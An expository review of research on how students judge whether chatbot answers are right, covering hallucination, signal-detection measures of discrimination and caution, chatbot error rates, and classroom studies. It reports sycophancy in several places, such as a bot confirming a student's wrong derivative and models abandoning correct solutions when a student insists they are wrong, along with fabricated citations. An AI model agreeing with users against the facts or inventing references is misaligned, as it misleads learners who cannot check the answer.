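# How students calibrate their trust in chatbot answers, and whether instruction changes it

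## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed questions in ordinary prose, and most students now use them. In annual surveys of full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom, the share who used any AI tool rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026 (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, *TrussTutor-Bench*, 2026). Chatbots' answers are usually right, but students tend to ask about subjects that are new to them, so they are often badly placed to notice when an answer is wrong. A novice is a user who does not know the subject well enough to judge an answer unaided.

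Researchers call trust calibrated when it is high where the chatbot is accurate and low where it is not. The term goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on how people deal with automated machinery. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) applies it to the classroom. A student who trusts too much copies errors into an essay, while one who trusts too little rejects good help or spends time confirming correct answers. Lessons on the subject usually come under the heading of AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them. Such lessons might make students better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only make them more suspicious, and a careless measurement would not distinguish the two.

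### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Many chatbots can also search the web or run calculations, which helps, but they still generate the reply in this way. Grammar, tone and the layout of a worked solution recur millions of times in the training text, so the model reproduces them well in any subject. A particular date or page number may occur there once or never, but the reply is just as fluent when the model lacks that fact.

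In one example from *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up for their own classes, a student asks for the derivative of x³ and the bot answers 3x. When the student repeats this answer, the bot confirms it. The correct answer is 3x², but the wrong one has the same form and is stated just as confidently, so only someone who already knows the rule will notice the missing exponent.

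A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or made up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some hallucination follows from the statistics of training, because a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will produce both. They argue that it persists because of how models are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers get the highest scores from models that always guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the effect with two models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to 52%. A ranking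 by right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did give an answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

Developers also refine their models with ratings from people, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Raters also prefer replies that agree with them, which contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false items, but the wording of the reply a student reads need not reflect those signals.

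*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that people rate well-structured, fluent text as more trustworthy whether or not it is accurate. People also trust answers with references, even invented ones, until they look the references up. Polish and citations are at least some evidence that a human author took care, but a chatbot can produce both with almost no effort.

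### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust and reliance are different things, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about the other. A student's trust in a chatbot is the belief that its answer is likely to be right. Reliance is what the student then does with the answer: accepts it, rejects it or checks it. (Haritz and colleagues use a broader definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, and they keep it apart from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system.)

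In everyday speech, people often mix up trust and reliance. An adult in the survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The chatbot does not become more accurate when less is at stake, but the person becomes more willing to act on its answer, which is reliance. Trust and reliance may also differ when a student in a hurry hands in an answer she half doubts, or when a careful student looks up an answer he firmly believes.

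A student's opinion of her own judgment is a third quantity. Apostolakis and colleagues at Boston University report that 84.2% of students in an introductory mechanics course there agreed, at the end of the spring 2026 semester, that they could evaluate whether an AI-generated solution was correct. Testing whether students can do this requires showing them a mixture of right and wrong solutions and counting how often they accept or reject each kind.

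The count has four boxes:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The student accepts it** | Sound decision | Over-reliance |
| **The student rejects it** | Under-reliance | Sound decision |

Verification means checking an answer against another source or by working it out oneself. It delays the student's choice, but the student still ends up in one of the same four boxes.

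Much of the worry about students and chatbots concerns only the upper right box, where students accept wrong answers. Suppose a school gives a lesson on hallucinations and its students then accept half as many wrong answers as before. They may have learned to recognise errors, or they may just as well have begun to reject all answers more often, including right ones. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the left-hand column, which records how students respond to right answers. A study that shows students only wrong answers has no data for that column.

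### Separating skill from caution

Two rates summarise the table. H is the share of right answers the student accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers the student accepts. A perfect judge has an H of 1 and an F of 0. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has 0.5 for both.

Signal detection theory converts these two rates into one number for skill and another for caution. In this model, the student forms an impression of how plausible each answer is. These impressions follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the curve for right answers centered somewhat higher on the plausibility scale. The student accepts any answer whose plausibility falls above some cut-off, and makes mistakes because the curves overlap.

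Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the student tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever her general readiness to accept. The acceptance threshold, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the peaks. A higher c means more caution. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

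The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. A student who accepts the same share of right answers as of wrong ones has a d′ of zero, whatever that share is.

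In a hypothetical example of how the formulas work, three students each judge the same 100 chatbot answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Student | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | H | F | d′ | c | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 | 80 |
| B | 56 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 68 |
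| C | 72 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 88 |

For student A, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.80) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.80. Student B has almost the same d′, which means the two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in caution. B accepts half as many wrong answers as A, so B would look better in a study that reported only over-reliance. But B also rejects 24 right answers where A rejects 4, and this extra caution reduces the number of sound decisions from 80 to 68. Student C has about the same threshold as B but far better discrimination, so C accepts fewer wrong answers and more right ones. A lesson that moved students from A's pattern to B's would only have made them more suspicious, while one that moved them to C's would have improved their judgment.

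A student who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also make 80 sound decisions, so A's modest skill does not raise A's total.

Counting sound decisions treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, though they often aren't. A student who rejects a right answer may lose five minutes checking a textbook, while one who accepts a wrong answer may still remember it as true at the exam. With the numbers above, B's caution is the better policy once accepting a wrong answer does more than two and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one. The best value of c therefore depends on the stakes and on how often the chatbot errs, but a higher d′ is an advantage whatever the stakes.

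If a student accepts every right answer, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers have to adjust H slightly before they can compute d′. The measure is also rough for one student on a short test, because with only 20 wrong answers, a single decision changes F by five percentage points. Averages over many students are more informative.

### What changes when errors are rare

The error rate is the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong on a given kind of question. If it falls from 20% to 5%, a student who accepts every answer is right 95% of the time. If the three students still accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, A makes about 91 sound decisions in 100, C about 90, and B about 70. All three do worse than the student who accepts everything, and C, the best judge of the three, falls slightly behind A. This happens because C catches four of the five errors but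 also rejects nine or ten good answers.

C could respond by accepting more answers. At C's level of discrimination, the threshold that maximizes sound decisions gives about 96 in 100, only one more than blind acceptance, so skill can now add little to the total. At that threshold, C would accept roughly three of every five wrong answers. C's original habits produce fewer sound decisions than blind acceptance, but they are still better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one.

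Rare errors are also hard to watch for, and users get less practice at catching them as chatbots improve. At a 5% error rate, a student who checks every answer finds about one mistake in every 20, and few people keep checking when it so rarely changes anything. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) makes the related point that a system that fails 5% of the time encourages reliance in a way that one that fails 30% of the time does not.

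Researchers face the same scarcity of errors. A realistic sample of 100 answers with five errors gives only five decisions from which to estimate F. For a more precise estimate, an experimenter has to include many more wrong answers than the chatbot would normally give, and students who notice this may raise their guard. Their thresholds in the laboratory are then a poor guide to the ones they use at home. Discrimination should carry over better because it does not depend directly on the proportion of errors.

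### How often current chatbots are wrong

A chatbot's error rate varies widely with the kind of question. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The systems scored about 92 to 96% on a standard multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, but about 12 to 63% on a test built to probe the limits of their factual knowledge. The researchers had switched off web search or told the chatbot not to use it, so ordinary users may get more accurate answers to the second kind of question.

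School science is among the easier subjects for chatbots. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), eight models got between 81% and 98% of the high school questions right in one attempt, and five of them reached 96% or more. Anyone can download these models, and most are small by current standards, so a student using a leading commercial chatbot can probably expect it to get at most a few per cent of similar questions wrong.

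Accuracy varies more in university engineering. In October 2026 Apostolakis and colleagues published results for thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Students meet such problems in a first course on statics. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 97.0% of them, and five others passed 90%. The weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 64.5%. In computer science, *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that the smaller models chose at least one wrong option on most of the 70 multiple-choice questions from student exercises.

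In one part of the statics test, the researchers gave each model a correct solution and a message in which a student insisted that the solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems that the models had already solved themselves, the share of correct solutions they rejected ranged from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash). The test had no neutral version of the question, so some of these rejections may not be sycophancy. Still, a student who checks correct work by voicing doubt to the same chatbot may end up with a wrong answer.

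Questions whose answers change with time and place are even harder. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots ahead of the November midterm elections. In an October sample, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in the same test, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web.

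The error rate also depends on how strictly one defines an error. Only 5.9% of the voting answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reported an average accuracy of 88.1% on questions about recent news. Gemini 3 Flash made one error in about 22 questions, and GPT-5 made one in about seven.

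Chatbots are least reliable when they give citations, which students often ask for. A language model can combine a real author and a real journal with an invented title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, models made up between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a larger test, of 13 models and about 375,000 citations, in which the range was 14% to 95%. The problem persists when the model can search the web. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier audits that the problem is worse on specialised or thinly covered topics, where students most need help finding sources. Expertise does not fully protect against it either, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds that a growing share of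 published scientific papers contain at least one reference that does not exist.

Most of these figures come from researchers who queried the models through an API, the connection software developers use, but students use the chat window. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions both ways and found that accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat window. Published scores may therefore slightly overstate the accuracy students get.

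Free and older models generally make more factual errors, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, reports at least one major factual error in 20.6% of replies from GPT-4o, 11.6% from the standard GPT-5 model and 4.8% from the version that reasons at length before it replies. OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT again in August 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) assigns GPT-5.6 Sol to the main paid plans and, by implication, GPT-5.6 Luna to free users. Compared with the previous model, Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on all three of the company's sets of difficult prompts. Luna's reduction was similar on medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% on the other two sets.

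The gap between Sol and Luna was far wider on the truss problems, where Sol got 95.5% right and Luna got 64.5%, although Apostolakis and colleagues tested the developer versions, which differ from those in ChatGPT. Both models came out in July 2026, so age cannot explain the difference. Across all thirteen models, release date predicted accuracy only weakly. For a student, knowing which model is answering is more useful than knowing that it is new.

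Because chatbots' accuracy varies between kinds of question, novices can also calibrate their trust by knowing where chatbots tend to fail, without judging any single answer on its merits. In another invented case, a student asks 100 science questions, 97 of which the chatbot answers correctly, and requests 100 references, 40 of which are real. She cannot tell a good answer from a bad one within either group, so her d′ on each is zero. But she accepts all the science answers and rejects every reference that she has not looked up. Over the 200 answers, her H is 0.71, her F is 0.05 and her d′ is about 2.2, slightly better than student C's.

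## Tests in which students judge whether an answer is right

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students at one university to judge both right and wrong answers. The study is small, but it used a model from late 2025, and several other tests include only wrong answers or only right ones.

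### Four solutions from GPT-5.1

The students responded to flyers and mailing lists and took the survey online, outside class. All of them had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, two from each subject, along with the option GPT-5.1 had picked and its short explanation. The students said whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. They were told not to use AI.

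| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper reverses these two results, but the counts are clear. The counts pooled over all students give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.3. The group therefore told right from wrong about as well as the invented student C, and was more cautious.

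The evidence that students were cautious is weaker than the evidence that they were skilled. Students rejected right answers sixteen times, but twelve of those rejections were on one question, which may simply have been hard. On the two mechanics questions, the difference was very small, with two mistakes of one kind and four of the other.

Before the survey, Deutsch and Oca measured how often GPT-5.1 gets such questions right. They took 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. They sent each question to the model 100 times as a screenshot. GPT-5.1 was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% of the time in electricity and magnetism. Both figures are well below models' scores on written school science questions, and the screenshots may be part of the reason.

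Many of the errors were consistent. GPT-5.1 never got three of the mechanics questions right, and on two of these it picked the same wrong option all 100 times. Both wrong solutions in the survey came from questions on which the model made the same mistake in most attempts. A student who checked such an answer by asking again would probably have received the same one.

With error rates this high, the students would do better by judging answers than by accepting them all. If they accepted and rejected answers at the same rates across the whole mechanics set, they would judge about 82 in 100 correctly, compared with 76 for someone who accepted everything. In electricity and magnetism, the figures would be about 85 and 57. The advantage disappears once the model's error rate falls below about 19%.

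Students who used AI more often did worse on the survey. The rank correlation between frequency of use and score was −0.364 (p = 0.025), where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The score is the number of sound decisions out of four. Deutsch and Oca call it "hallucination detection accuracy", although most of the mistakes were rejections of right answers. Heavy users may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more right ones, or both. With 38 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to nearly zero. The direction of influence is also unclear, because students who find physics hard have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

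### A graded question that most students got wrong

The result was very different at King's Business School in London, where only 20% of 211 second-year students of economics and management found the error in an answer from ChatGPT (Dang and Nguyen, 2025, *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*). The answer was part of the coursework for a compulsory course in econometrics, which applies statistics to economic questions. The question carried 15% of the marks for the assessment, according to Dang and Nguyen's article for Innovation News Network, *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* The instructions told students to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. ChatGPT 3.5, a weak model by current standards, had produced the answer in August 2023.

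Students with strong academic results, good writing and good interpretive skills were more likely to find the error. Skill in applying memorised knowledge helped less, and men and women differed in their success. Scepticism about AI also predicted success, but this is hard to interpret. Attitudes were surveyed after the coursework, and if the measure of scepticism came from that survey, finding the error may have made students sceptical. The test also included only one answer, which was wrong, so it is unclear whether the sceptics would have rejected a right answer too.

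By the final exam, students who had missed the error did as well as those who had found it. Dang and Nguyen credit the feedback that followed the coursework. But the course published solutions and feedback for the whole cohort, so there was no group without feedback for comparison, and the rest of the term's teaching may have closed the gap.

### Why detection rates differ so widely

The two studies defined success differently. Engineering students only had to say whether a solution was right, so guessing would catch half of the wrong ones. Business students had to identify what was wrong in a passage of fluent text, which guessing rarely achieves. The engineering questions were also multiple choice, so a student who worked out that the answer was B could reject a solution that chose C without finding the flaw in its explanation.

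Some errors are also harder to spot than others. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe exam questions in a power engineering course at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which students had to find, explain and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. In autumn 2023, most students succeeded with solutions from GPT-4. In spring 2025, the solution came from o1, a stronger model, and only 11 of 30 students found all three errors, while 7 found none.

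The main error was a plausible choice of strategy. The task was to design a circuit that cancels reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work. The amount to be cancelled varied between −36 and 60 units, and the circuit could cancel it exactly at only two points in that range. The model's design used the two ends, and most of its later calculations were correct, but this leaves up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Using points a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range would leave at most 24 units uncancelled anywhere.

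One student first solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and then did not know how to go on. Verification by one's own working fails when the student and the model make the same mistake. The 2023 and 2025 exams used different problems, so they don't provide a clean comparison of the two models. Still, it would not be surprising if better models made fewer obvious errors and left mostly subtle ones. (A later model, o3, did far better on all of these problems.)

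The signs students say they look for are better suited to catching obvious errors than to catching a well-organised solution built on a poor strategy, which has none of these signs. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, a 2026 analysis of students' comments, slightly less than half of the remarks about recognising a hallucination mentioned answers that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. Nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were trivial, too long, too general or off the point.

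Other methods depend less on how an answer looks. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes how students dealt with invented theories in AI suggestions about their writing. Some tried to verify the theory or the journal, some noticed that the theory conflicted with what they had learned, and some withheld judgment until they could read more. A novice can look up a journal, but noticing a conflict requires knowledge of the subject.

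In February 2023, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein surveyed 102 first- and second-year physics students in Göttingen for *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023). For each of three questions, the students rated three flawed explanations by ChatGPT and a correct one by the researchers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. On the easy and medium questions, students rated the correct explanation as the most accurate, and the margin was wider among those who thought they knew the topic well.

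The hardest question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. Students rated a vague ChatGPT explanation about buoyancy and currents almost as accurate as the correct one. Those who rated their own knowledge higher did no better on this question. Across the three questions, ratings of accuracy correlated with ratings of language at between 0.45 and 0.60. Students may have thought an explanation was more accurate because it was well written, but they may also have found it clearer because they believed it.

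Partial knowledge can lead students to doubt an answer for the wrong reasons. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) asked 24 groups of three students in an introductory physics course to evaluate o4-mini's solution to a problem about a small ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The model set up much of the physics but skipped the numerical calculation and gave only a qualitative answer. Fifteen of the groups had prepared by solving a related problem themselves. Many of these groups accepted the solution largely because it looked polished and organised. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their own misconceptions about physics, and a yes-or-no test would have counted their doubts as successful detection.

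The other nine groups had prepared by criticising an AI solution using 15 guiding questions, and they more often noticed the missing calculation and undefined symbols. The comparison is qualitative, and every group judged the same flawed solution, so it can't show whether the guiding questions would also have made students harsher on a good one.

In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, a 2026 study of 20 physics students, no student accepted an AI solution as valid after a first reading, although all 20 solutions were correct. Twelve students had trouble following the mathematics, even though it was at the level of their course. Withholding judgment is reasonable when a student can't follow the argument, and some of these students may have accepted the solution later. But in a test with only wrong answers, the same reluctance would have looked like perfect detection.

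Students' judgments probably also depend on whether they know to look for mistakes. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) let 27 students with a background in physics use ChatGPT 3.5 on four problems adapted from a physics olympiad, without warning them about its limitations. Students could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and rated 57% of the wrong replies and 91% of the right ones as good. These percentages appear to exclude neutral ratings and correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.8.

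The difficulty of the problems could explain why these students were worse than the engineering students at telling right answers from wrong ones. The larger difference is that they had a far more lenient threshold for accepting an answer. Students in an Estonian experiment similarly accepted 52% of wrong answers, and students in one statistics lesson reported only 15% of errors.

Students who are explicitly asked to judge an answer can still get it wrong, as the business students showed. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which twelve programmers, eleven of them students, assessed answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They could run the code and search the web, but they failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. They each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, with a chatbot's answer and a human's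 answer to every question, which left roughly two minutes per answer.

Higher stakes did not go with better detection in these studies. The students in London and at Georgia Tech were working for marks, but detection was highest in the engineering survey, where nothing was at stake. The graded tasks were harder, so this doesn't show that marks make students careless. The samples also differed, since a compulsory course includes students with little interest in the subject or in AI, whereas people who volunteer for a survey on AI errors are probably more interested than average. No study changed one of these factors while holding the others constant, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown.

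### Confidence in one's own verdict

If students knew when their judgments were likely to be wrong, they could check only those answers, and trouble telling right answers from wrong ones would do less harm. Deutsch and Oca found little sign that students can do this. Most of the students' confidence ratings were high, whether or not their judgments were correct. Students accepted wrong solutions six times, several times with high confidence, and those who rejected right solutions reported confidence ranging from low to high. Because the students made only 22 mistakes, the study could have missed a modest relation between confidence and accuracy.

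In the survey, students also rated how confident they were in their general ability to detect hallucinations. More confident students tended to do somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.301, p = 0.066). This could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that self-assessment can replace a test.

Students' confidence in their verdicts may depend mainly on how clearly right or wrong an answer seems. In *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 study, novice software engineering students judged 962 AI outputs and rated their confidence in each verdict on a five-point scale. The same student was usually less confident about an output that seemed to have minor flaws than about one that seemed perfect. Average confidence was 4.6 for the five outputs that students classed as major hallucinations. These ratings reflect what students perceived, however, and an answer with a well-disguised error would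 also look entirely right.

Students who are wary of chatbots in general do not necessarily doubt a particular answer or notice its mistakes. In the study by Borse and colleagues, groups that accepted the flawed solution uncritically tended to be fairly confident in it while remaining cautious about AI tools in general. The physics students surveyed by Dahlkemper and colleagues mostly agreed that chatbots' answers are not always correct (an average of 4.27 on a five-point scale), but they still had difficulty with the question about the paper scraps.

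Dang and Nguyen also tested whether students' confidence falls when they learn how few of them found the error. Two months after the econometrics coursework, they told a random half of the students that only 20% of the cohort had found it, and then surveyed both halves. Only 43 students replied. The text of their companion paper, *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (2025), reports that the informed students were less confident that they could detect AI errors. Its table shows the opposite, with averages of 3.35 for the informed students and 1.69 for the others on a four-point scale. Swapped column headings would explain the contradiction, but the result is not usable until Dang and Nguyen correct the text or the table.

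### Citations that students could have looked up

A novice may lack the knowledge to judge a physics solution, but anyone with access to a library database can check whether a cited article exists. Yulia Sevryugina and Diego Vargas studied a citation-checking assignment in two chemistry courses at the University of Michigan and published their results in 2026. According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, students wrote essays with ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot and had to check every reference the chatbot proposed. A lecture beforehand warned them about invented references and showed them how to confirm the details in databases.

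Of 456 AI-generated citations, 47% had at least one fabricated element. The fabricated element was typically the year, issue or volume, but in the average essay about 26% of references also had a wrong title. Citations to well-known multidisciplinary journals were accurate more often than citations to the specialist chemistry journals that matter most in these courses. Only 58% of the references that students confirmed as real were relevant to the essay, so a student who checks only whether an article exists will still accept many irrelevant ones.

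Despite the lecture and the explicit instruction to check, 49% of the students' reports contained fabricated references. Some of these may have been real articles with a wrong volume number, a less serious mistake than citing an article that does not exist. Even so, students left in errors that a database search could have exposed.

Students often spent more than an hour checking references and combining the chatbot's text with their own, and some became less interested in using AI for later assignments. The authors suggest that time pressure, overconfidence and disengagement may explain the failures. None of these is a lack of discrimination in the usual sense. A student who skips the search accepts the citation without judging it, and a test of how well she judges plausible-looking references would not predict whether she skips the search.

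### When nobody asks for a verdict

In a verdict task, the researcher asks students to judge an answer and gives them time to do so, whereas students doing homework must decide for themselves whether an answer needs judging, usually while thinking about something else. The olympiad experiment came closer to homework because students were using ChatGPT to solve problems. Each reply had rating buttons beside it, but students rated only 165 of the replies to their 272 prompts. Krupp and colleagues report that students also took 62% of their final answers from ChatGPT. One participant described the method as copying everything and typing it in, "and that was it".

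The questions also differ from those students ask at home. Half of the solutions in the engineering survey were wrong, which may have made students more suspicious. At home, students may have no answer options to compare and no answer key, and they are more likely to ask about what they do not understand. The 92% detection rate is therefore probably too high for homework, even with the same students and model.

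Collecting students' verdicts during real work solves some of these problems, but the verdicts alone don't show whether students missed errors. Students in *Beyond Correctness* rated 82.2% of the 962 outputs as perfect, 17.3% as having minor flaws and 0.5% as having major hallucination errors. The AI may have made very few serious errors, or the students may have missed them. To find out, someone who knows the subject has to grade the same outputs independently. And when students have to rate every output, their ratings don't show how often they would have stopped to judge one on their own.

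## Experiments in which students learn from wrong answers

When a chatbot makes a mistake during a lesson, the student has to notice it while still learning the subject. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, the statistics lesson in which learners reported only 15% of errors. Other experiments have found less harm, and in one of them learners improved even though all the feedback they received contained errors.

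### A statistics lesson with planted errors

Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in an online learning environment like Coursera's. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, so the results do not directly apply to schoolchildren. Participants worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot whenever they liked, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li teaches. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were learning.

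To catch these errors, participants could open an online textbook or search the web at any time. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Even so, learners had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can master the material.

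Li and colleagues did not randomly assign individual students to groups, which makes this a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They tried to adjust for such differences statistically. A gap of at least 30 percentage points is large, though, and some of it would probably remain under a stricter design.

Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but if most had noticed, their scores should not have fallen by half. In Deutsch and Oca's engineering survey, by contrast, students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but they were not new to the subject and only had to judge the solutions.

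### Why a novice's own knowledge is a poor check

Some participants in the statistics lesson checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves time and works well for experts but fails for novices.

Suppose a chatbot tells a learner that a p-value of 0.03 in a drug trial means there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect. This is a common mistake. The figure means that if the drug had no effect, a result at least as strong as the one observed would occur 3% of the time. A learner who has never heard of p-values has no belief that conflicts with the chatbot's statement, so she sees no reason to check it. A learner who already has the misconception will think the chatbot has confirmed it, and might have rejected the correct definition because it conflicted with his belief.

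Novices find right and wrong answers about equally plausible, so more caution would only make them doubt more of both. They can tell the two apart by checking a textbook, but only if they check even the answers that look right.

Other participants accepted replies because they thought the chatbot knew better, especially on topics that were new to them. Li told Stevens that chatbots' eloquence and confidence encourage this. (In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues examined the effects of expressed uncertainty and shorter replies.)

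Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. They may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only more cautious. Finding errors may also have lowered their trust.

Errors affected some learners more than others. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. When errors appeared, practice scores fell more for women and for learners who knew less statistics. Learners who know the subject may do better partly because they can use their own method, whether or not they report the error. It is unclear why women's scores fell more, and with 177 participants, comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

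Feedback errors may be especially harmful when they confirm a student's own mistake. *Beyond Correctness: Evaluating and Improving LLM Feedback in Statistical Education* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues for the claim that students find it harder to detect an error in feedback that calls their wrong answer right than in feedback that calls their right answer wrong. A student who is told that her wrong answer is right will probably move on, because she has little reason to check it again.

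Chatbot tutors can make frequent errors in judging students' work. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children worked on tasks in Scratch, a visual programming language, with a tutor based on Google's Gemini. The researchers classified 1,170 of the tutor's responses in classrooms. In 555 of these, the work contained a mistake, and the tutor missed it in 371, about two thirds. In one example, it told a child that some blocks were nested correctly when they were not. It found fault with correct work in 48 responses. In a smaller pilot, the tutor missed 8 of 45 mistakes.

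### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025). They randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups, and each learner worked on twelve problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model. One group's messages were all correct, half of the second group's contained errors, and all of the third group's did. The fourth group received no feedback. The researchers measured how much learners' scores improved on identical questions asked before and after the lesson.

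Learners whose feedback was always accurate and learners whose feedback always contained errors both improved significantly, and both gained more than learners who got no feedback. Those whose feedback always contained errors also spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than those who got none. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and may have thought harder about the mathematics as a result.

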